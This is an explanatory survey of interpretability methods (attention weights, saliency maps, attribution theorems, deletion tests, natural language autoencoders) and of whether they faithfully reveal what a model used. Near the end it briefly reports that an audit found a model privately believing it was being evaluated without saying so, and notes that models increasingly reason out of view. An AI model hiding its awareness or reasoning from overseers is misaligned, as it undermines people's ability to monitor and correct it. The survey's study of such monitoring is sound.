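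Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Attention and gradients correlated at 0.37 on average for film reviews and at only about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. A simpler network that processed each word separately reached about 0.65 on both, which suggests that mixing information between word positions caused much of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the true measure of a word's importance.

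Then they kept the trained network fixed and changed the attention scores. In a review containing "what a waste of time", the network had attended strongly to "waste". They found a very different set of scores that emphasised "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Such alternatives were common across their datasets. The clearest exception was spotting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and changing the scores for positive cases did change the prediction.

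Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention scores correctly ranked the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors had come to represent. They set the highest score to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the effect with that of zeroing a randomly chosen score. Zeroing the highest usually had the larger effect, but in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the decision. They also removed vectors one after another until the decision flipped. In every network that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Serrano and Smith point out that their test ignores whether the decision was correct, so a network that errs still counts as interpretable if its scores identify what led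 to the error.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but disputed the argument from alternative scores. A network's attention scores are computed by parts trained together with the rest of it, they argued, so scores invented separately for each review don't belong to any actual model. They also objected that "existence does not entail exclusivity". A classifier that reduces 179 words to one number can reach that number in many ways, and the existence of another way doesn't make the one it used a false explanation.

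Their experiments partly supported both sides. When they forced the network to attend equally to every word, its results on two news datasets hardly changed, so those datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. They then trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked, though the attention scores differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, they used each set of scores to weight the words in a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original attention, 0.50 with the imitator's and 0.40 with equal weights. The original scores evidently contained information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show which words the original network's decisions depended on.

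Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the answer depended on whether "explanation" meant a plausible account or a faithful one. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but advised caution to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". An analyst checking the plant summary needs more than a plausible account, so the two camps were closer on the point that concerns her than their papers' titles suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

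### Tests on generative models

Those experiments manipulated a single attention layer in a classifier. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried something similar on four small generative models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain context, so they added a constant to the scaled products for those tokens, in every head and layer, just before the softmax. The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%.

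The models' use of earlier text didn't improve to match. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant gain at any distance. On the study's measure of decline with distance, OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by as much as 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs.

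Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is largely descriptive and doesn't drive how models use context. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion suggests. They confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions away, while the failures to improve matter most at 40 to 90. The shift was also small, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 per token in OPT-1.3B. They also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but one of their main comparisons seems to contradict this. OPT-1.3B's attention faded less than the smaller LLaMA's, and at 80 tokens it ranked the right name above three decoys in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that a token with more attention must have more influence.

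Santana and Vico reached a similar result by changing the text. They gave Qwen3.5-4B tasks that required a tool that always failed, then inserted a message after repeated failures. One version, in conversational English, told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. This message received an average attention score of 0.43, and the model abandoned 36% of the tasks. A version with the same words in scrambled order received 0.55, the highest of the five messages tested, but the model abandoned only 8%, the same as with no message. Santana and Vico attribute the extra attention to the unusual wording. They measured only one layer, so other layers may have behaved differently. If the pattern carries over to document analysis, a badly scanned paragraph could get the darkest shading on the panel because it is garbled.

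Attention weights can still help estimate how much each part of the input influenced a response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted random parts of the input in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and used the changes in the probability of the model's response to learn how much to rely on each attention head. The weighted combination of heads then predicted the effect of deletions in new texts about as well as methods that run many deletions on every text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Learning this combination took 64,000 runs of the model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* takes the same approach to images, but trains only on cases in which the model's final answer was correct. Someone using such a tool to catch errors would need evidence that it also works when the answer is wrong.

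### What a highlighted passage supports

If the darkest shading falls on "resumed production", the analyst can infer that the heads and layers chosen for the display gave large weights to those positions while the model wrote its summary. That is a good reason to read the whole sentence, which may begin with "officials denied". The shading doesn't show that the phrase made the model more likely to write "operating", or that the summary would have been different without the phrase.

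To find out whether a model's conclusion depended on a passage, someone has to remove the passage and run the model again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test their scores by deleting the highest-scoring passages, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does the same with the steps of a model's written reasoning. Changing the passage tests something slightly different, whether the conclusion depended on what the passage said. If the analyst replaces "resumed" with "suspended" and the summary still describes the plant as operating, the conclusion didn't depend on what that phrase said.

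Removing text to see whether the output changes can also mislead. If reports A and C both describe a restart, deleting either one may change nothing, even though deleting both would change what the model writes. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem with redundant components inside a model. The altered text also has to be something the model can handle, as does an image with greyed-out patches. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness, under which scores must predict the effects of interventions of a kind the model was trained on. Deleting a whole report leaves an ordinary prompt with two reports, but deleting only "resumed production" leaves "officials denied that the plant had", and the summary might then change because the sentence is broken.

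## Whether an attribution map reports what the model used

An attribution map is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces the person looking at it. A map can have either property without the other. Suppose a classifier identifies cement plants in satellite images by relying on a date stamp in the corner. A map that highlights the date stamp is faithful, though an analyst may think the software is broken, while a map that highlights the plant's chimney is plausible but wrong about the model.

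In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes both properties from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal such as making a better decision. Nobody can directly observe how a large model reaches its decisions, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. Sun points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different things, so a map can pass one and fail another.

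### Comparing maps with an expert's outline

An obvious test is whether the map highlights what an expert would look at. For a chest X-ray benchmark with a test set of 668 images, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a lung lesion. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers trained networks to label the images, produced heat maps with seven methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and turned the strongly coloured part of each map into an outline. They scored its overlap with the first two radiologists' outline by dividing the area both outlines covered by the area at least one covered.

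Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 76% lower. On an easier test, which required only that the hottest point fall inside the outline, Grad-CAM did 29% worse than the radiologists. The maps could be poor even when the network was accurate. The network scored 0.969 at recognising pacemakers, tubes and other devices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet the average overlap for devices was only 0.16.

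A poor match may mean that the network relied on something outside the outline, in which case the map has revealed a problem with the network. It may also mean that the network relied on the pacemaker and the map put the colour in the wrong place, which can easily happen when software stretches a 14-by-14 grid over an image 2,000 pixels wide. Both could be true at once, and overlap scores can't distinguish between them. A good match is ambiguous too, since a map that always coloured the middle of the chest would overlap with most enlarged hearts, whatever the network had used. The benchmark measures how well heat maps locate disease, which is useful to a radiologist, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful to what the network used.

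### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test maps without knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map depends on what a network has learned, then destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Their first test does this to the network's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
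2. Replace the parameters in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer as well, then the next, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as the rank correlation between pixel scores.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt". A new network trains on these images until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of them, which it can do only by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces similar maps for this network and a properly trained one, those maps can't explain how images relate to their correct labels.

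Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network's ReLU units, which gives cleaner-looking maps. Its map of a bird stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Adebayo and colleagues compare the results with those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

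When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's top layers, the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. But when they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the bird was still recognizable after they had randomized several blocks of layers. Because the method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, a bright bird against a dark background stays visible even if the gradients are noise. A panel that shows only the strength of each score would hide the change in sign, and an analyst could mistake the map of a useless network for a real explanation.

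Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these results depend on the images and the task. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so the correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and the map for a random network might too. The similarity between the two maps would then be no evidence against the method.

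Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups, in this case the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. For each network, the maps highlighted the object it had been trained to name.

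This shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on the model, so the earlier failures don't rule the method out for every use. The evidence is limited, however, because it consists mainly of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, and because Yona and Greenfeld concentrated on random parameters and didn't repeat the test with shuffled labels. The maps that failed also remain unhelpful, because if an image gives the same map with a trained network and a random one, an analyst can't use that map to find out what the trained network learned.

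Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but think this requirement may be too weak to tell good methods from bad. In their tasks, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass the test. A satellite image of a cement plant contains many objects, so it seems closer to their images than to a lone digit. The developers of the plant classifier would still have to run the test on their own network and images.

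### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Even if a map depends on the model, an analyst may be unable to tell from it how the model behaves, such as whether the plant's score would rise or fall if there were a few more trucks in the yard. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that analysts can't reliably answer such questions using scores from a large family of methods. The three plant models with identical Shapley bars are one example, but the theorem applies far more widely.

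It covers methods that are complete and linear. Let Φⱼ(f, μ, x) be the score that a method gives feature j for model f and input x, with baseline μ, which may be one input or a whole distribution of them. Completeness is the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients, here with the model's output averaged over the baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

For a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), a linear method must give each feature the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

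Two more conditions must hold. Part of the baseline must lie outside the range of values that the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that, for any model in it, the class includes others that behave the same near the input but continue differently elsewhere, in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second condition.

Now take two possible descriptions of how the model responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value. Under g⁰ the output rises with the feature, and under g¹ it falls. The analyst looks at the scores and uses any rule she likes to decide between them. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of choosing g⁰ across all models for which g⁰ is correct. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of choosing g¹ across all models for which g¹ is correct. The theorem states that

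specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An analyst who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution score but behave differently. Three invented classifiers can illustrate this. Each uses only the truck count, and each is applied to a plant with 30 trucks, with a baseline of zero trucks. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes the length of its attribution bar at f(30) − f(0), where f is the classifier's output.

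| Trucks in the yard | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 30 (this plant) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Bar for trucks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Models D and E have bars of the same length, but more trucks would raise D's score and lower E's. Models D and F respond identically to a few more or fewer trucks, but F's bar has zero length. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for every possible attribution score and every pattern of behaviour near the input.

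Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values don't establish this.

The theorem is consistent with the bars being correct. The bar of 0.80 correctly shows the difference between the model's scores for this plant and the baseline, and an analyst can use it to learn that difference. The theorem also describes the worst case across a class of models, so someone who knows more about the model, for example that it is linear, may be able to do better. For a small enough change, the plain gradient gives a reliable answer.

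Attribution methods might also work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was near guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests were about individual pixels, though, and an analyst is more likely to ask about an object such as a chimney, so the tabular results seem more relevant to a panel.

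Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. To find out whether the output is sensitive to one feature, they try n random values within δ of the present one and look for any change in output larger than ε. This never reports a sensitivity that isn't there. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the method detects a real sensitivity with a probability of at least

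1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect it 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, with the same settings, about 20,000 runs would detect a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time. An image therefore needs far more runs than the truck count, unless the analyst varies a few meaningful regions instead of separate pixels.

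### Deleting what the map highlights

Researchers also grade the maps themselves by changing the input. For text, a faithful map should do well on two standard deletion tests. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when researchers delete the highest-scoring words. Sufficiency measures how much confidence remains when they keep only those words.

Deleting words creates unnatural inputs, so a large drop in the model's confidence in these tests may result from the broken text rather than from the map having picked the right words.

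Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each map with random choices of words. In their example, a review mentions "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and the model's score for "positive" is 0.78 with the full text and 0.50 with no text. If attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the score with only these words left is 0.72, they preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. The software then repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the attention words preserve more of the signal than 46 of these sets, their win rate is 92%. The expected win rate for random highlighting is 50%.

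The same highlighted words do worse when Basu and Chakraborty replace the other words with words from other reviews instead of deleting them. The score falls to 0.61, the highlighted words preserve only 39% of the signal, and their win rate is 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty ran these tests on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks and two kinds of score, attention and gradients. They highlighted the top 20% of tokens by score. In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and score had a win rate below 50%, so the highlighted tokens usually preserved the model's output less well than random ones. They call these results "anti-faithful". Fourteen of the 18 came from gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a".

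The term is somewhat strong for some of these results, since about half of the 18 win rates were within five percentage points of 50%. Still, a panel whose highlighting is no better than random would be useless for finding out what the model relied on. The attention scores were averages over all layers and heads, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found to be a poor way to use attention. A better way of combining them might have done well.

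Switching between deletion and replacement sometimes reversed the verdict. When the model Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. For long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Basu and Chakraborty treat win rates above 55% as positive evidence, and switching methods moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that threshold. They recommend running both tests and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the map.

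The wording of the prompt also mattered. On the same sentence task, the win rate for gradients in GPT-2, a small older model, ranged from 15% to 69% across three prompts. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time, which is roughly chance with three possible answers, so results might vary less with a more capable model. But developers who test a panel with one prompt can't assume the result will hold when they reword the prompt.

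Deletion tests tend to overrate explanations when they lack a random comparison. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty graded explanations consisting of steps from a model's written reasoning. A standard deletion score and the win rate differed on comprehensiveness in 53 of 120 cases, and the standard score was the favourable one in 49 of those. Removing almost any steps damaged the output, so the selected steps looked important.

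Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful highlights resemble the ones people choose. For three models on the sentence task, they measured how much the highlighted tokens overlapped with those that human annotators had marked as the reasons for the answer. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between −0.04 and 0.04 in every model, though with about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation of up to about 0.14. So for these models at least, an analyst would learn little or nothing about a map's faithfulness from seeing that it highlights the words she would have chosen. Sun's comparison of three kinds of highlighting supports this. Highlighting pairs of related phrases did best on most measures, but comprehensiveness traded off against agreement with human annotators.

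### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some researchers delete words probabilistically, so that a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off between important and unimportant words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this method favours attribution methods that give high scores to everything, because more of the text remains. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, and Integrated Gradients kept 18. As a result, random scores came second out of eight methods on the sufficiency test, far ahead of Integrated Gradients.

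Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. It raises each word's score s to a power α, chosen so that the average of the new scores equals π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For example, three words with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 would keep 37% of the text on average. With α = 0.5 the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keeps 53%. The order of the words stays the same, so methods now compete on which words they favour.

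Huang and Chan tested nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every attribution method beat random scores on average on the sufficiency test, but some didn't on the comprehensiveness test. For one of the two models, random scores averaged 0.499, in the middle of a range from 0.490 to 0.520. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average for both models.

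The attribution methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Either way, it is a problem for panels, which usually highlight a few words, because the results don't show that the five darkest words on the screen influenced the model more than five random ones. Even with the correction, the altered texts are unnatural, because the software blanks out words inside the model, which never happens with ordinary text.

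### Turning internal activity into text

Newer tools are designed to describe in words a language model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such method, developed at the AI company Anthropic. It uses two copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and estimates the activation from it. Training rewards the pair for estimates close to the original activation.

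For the plant summary, the verbalizer might write "a factory resuming work, but the source sounds doubtful" at the moment the model chooses the word "operating". If that description were true, the analyst would learn much more from it than from shading on "resumed production". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and backed up these findings with independent methods.

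However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, a verbalizer could write "a ship leaving harbour" whenever the activation represents a factory restarting. A reconstructor trained with it could learn this code and recover the activation perfectly, even though the description would mislead the analyst.

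A complete mismatch like this seems unlikely, because both copies start with an ordinary command of English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. False details are a more realistic worry. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that during training the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but contained more details that the context didn't support. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer on the full range of activations that fit a description. In tests on three families of models, it kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

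Reconstruction scores can also look better than they are. If all the activations in a layer are similar, even a reconstruction from the wrong description will be fairly close. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this with a floor, the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong to them:

adjusted score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

A similarity of 0.9 with a floor of 0.8 gives an adjusted score of only 0.5. The paper also audits descriptions claim by claim, including 1,517 claims about activations in Qwen-2.5-7B. But its definition of faithfulness doesn't cover whether a description captures what the model goes on to compute, and an analyst would need to know that to judge why the model wrote "operating".

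Another approach, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers using gradients averaged over many positions in text. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they call the result preliminary.

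Anthropic has practical reasons for developing such tools. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey argued that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. If a panel used such a method and indicated that the model had relied on the trucks, the analyst would still have to change the truck count and rerun the model to check.

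## Whether knowing what the model used shows that it is right

Suppose the plant classifier's attribution map has passed every test of faithfulness, so the analyst knows that the chimney and the truck yard really did produce most of the score of 0.91. To treat the map as a check on the conclusion, she needs an argument with four premises:

1. The map is faithful to the model.
2. The reviewer knows which features ought to matter.
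3. A wrong conclusion leaves a visible mark on the map, such as strong colour somewhere irrelevant.
4. The reviewer notices the mark and interprets it correctly.

If all four premises hold, she will catch every error. Faithfulness tests leave the first in doubt for many maps, and only experiments with reviewers can show whether the fourth is true. The second and third can be false even if the map is perfectly faithful and she reads it correctly.

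The argument also leaves out false alarms. If right conclusions often have odd-looking maps too, she will reject many of them. Suppose that 80 of 100 conclusions are right, and that odd maps accompany 6 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. (These figures are invented.) Rejecting every conclusion with an odd map catches 6 errors and throws away 8 right answers. Of the 86 conclusions with normal maps, 14 are still wrong. In terms of odds,

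odds of error given a normal map = (20/80) × (0.70/0.90) ≈ 0.19

where 0.70 and 0.90 are the shares of wrong and right conclusions that have normal maps. Seeing a normal map has lowered the chance of error from 20% to 16%. The closer the two shares are, the less she learns.

### Errors that leave no mark

A model can rely on the right part of the input and still misread it. In an example from Fok and Weld, a film review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If a model labels the review positive because of its opening, the label is wrong, but highlighting the praise makes it look well supported. At the cement plant, a map might highlight a white plume above the chimney. The highlighting would be the same whether the plume was kiln exhaust or steam from a boiler that heats the offices, so the analyst would still have to identify the plume herself.

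Other errors come from evidence the model never received. If the plant's only kiln cracked yesterday and a local newspaper reported it, last week's image still shows the trucks and the plume, and the map cannot show the crack. Sometimes nobody has the missing evidence. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults. The model makes the same prediction for both, and any map computed from the file and the prediction will also be the same, so no reviewer could use it to tell which prediction is wrong.

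Some cues, such as brightness, belong to the whole image, so an ordinary heat map has no particular place to show them. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned to use brightness, scoring 0.97 on similar test images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.64 when brightness was no longer linked to the class. To measure how much attribution brightness received, the researchers fed the networks lightness as a separate channel and calculated that channel's share. Four of the five attribution methods gave it a larger share in bright images and a smaller share in dark ones, largely regardless of what the network had learned.

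*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes sensitivity to geometric transformations as another spurious behaviour that attribution methods can miss. For example, a plant classifier might change its answer when someone rotates the image, while its attribution map still highlights the chimney.

### Odd maps beside right conclusions

A classifier that relies on a spurious cue, such as the month, can still reach the right conclusion. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason. They point out that even a reviewer who doesn't reject the answer has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

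It is also hard to know which features ought to matter. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues put a translucent watermark on half of their cat pictures and half of their dog pictures. The watermark gave no clue to the animal, but a network might still need to detect it to correct for its effect on the fur underneath. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.89 both on pictures like these and on pictures with no watermarks. Clark and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to reject or "correct" a network for using a watermark in this way. The plant classifier could similarly use a strip of bare ground outside the fence to judge how bright the day was, which would help it tell whether the pale roof is covered with snow. An analyst who saw colour outside the fence on the attribution map would probably suspect a fault.

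A feature can also be dependable without causing the thing it predicts. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, a genetic disposition produces both the symptoms that lead to a diagnosis and changes visible on a scan. Because this biological link is stable, a model can use the scan to predict the diagnosis, even though the scan doesn't cause it. Likewise, whether trucks are a spurious cue depends on whether they go together with cement production at the sites where the agency uses the model. The analyst needs knowledge of the cement trade to judge that, because the map doesn't provide it.

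### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

An odd map may still help a reviewer discover that a model is faulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested this for cues the reviewer doesn't know about. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

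To create faulty networks, the researchers added a cue to the training images of only one class. The cue was a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then added the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the cue's class. They classified a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

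Next they compared each network's maps with an ideal map for a faulty network, one that colours only the cue. On their similarity score, identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score below 0.005. For dog photographs that contained the tag, the averages were as follows. (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image.)

| Method | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
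| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps coloured the tag whether or not the network relied on it. With plain gradients, the sound network's maps resembled an ideal faulty network's maps slightly more than the faulty network's own maps did. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, with similarity scores of 0.67 against 0.46 using Integrated Gradients. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

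An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert her to the fault. Their figures support this less clearly than they support the finding about false alarms. For hand X-rays, the two networks' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four methods, which is weak on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has only one network and can't make that comparison.

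Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with attribution maps, and a warning about spurious cues didn't change either figure. The median was below 3 only in the group that received both the warning and a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user names in advance.

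Clark and colleagues found similar false alarms with their watermark. The first training set had it on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. The second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whichever set the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, but its role in training, as a clue or a distraction, explained only 2% to 3%.

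These maps may have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark probably affected their output. A map could correctly show that effect and still not help analysts find out whether the network had learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested one common type of network, with each method at its default settings, and other combinations of network, method and settings may do better.

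In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued, in reply to Adebayo and colleagues, that maps contain information about hidden cues that people can't see. They replaced the human reviewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes, taught the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using maps from 140 of them, and tested it on maps from the other 60. With maps made by Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes, depending on the cue, and about 99% or more on the other. On the second set, it did almost as well with pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it, although their maps contained no obvious sign that a person could use.

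Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores. In a toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.97 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1.00 for perfect maps. The high score for noise may depend on the images, since Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images.

The reply shows that the information can be there, but the cue was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from dozens of networks that its makers knew to be faulty in exactly this way. An agency could assemble such a collection only for cues it had already thought of. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) starts closer to the agency's position, with one trained model and no list of its faults, and investigates whether summaries of maps across many images can guide an audit.

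### Answers that come with a certificate

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it allows verification, and they illustrate this with a maze. A person asks an AI whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answer if the path is valid and solves the maze herself if it isn't.

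Fok and Weld compare the path to what computer scientists call a certificate. For a class of problems called NP-complete, every known method of finding a solution can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed solution is quick. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

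Such checks often work in only one direction. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a dead end doesn't prove that it has none. At the cement plant, a dated photograph of fresh clinker (the kiln's product) leaving the kiln would show that it had run, but no single photograph could show that it was idle all month. A heat map over the chimney proves neither, because the analyst could confirm every detail of it without learning whether the kiln had run.

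Under the theory, faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. Fok and Weld note that people often reach an answer by intuition and construct the justification later. That doesn't matter if the justification lets someone else check the answer. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

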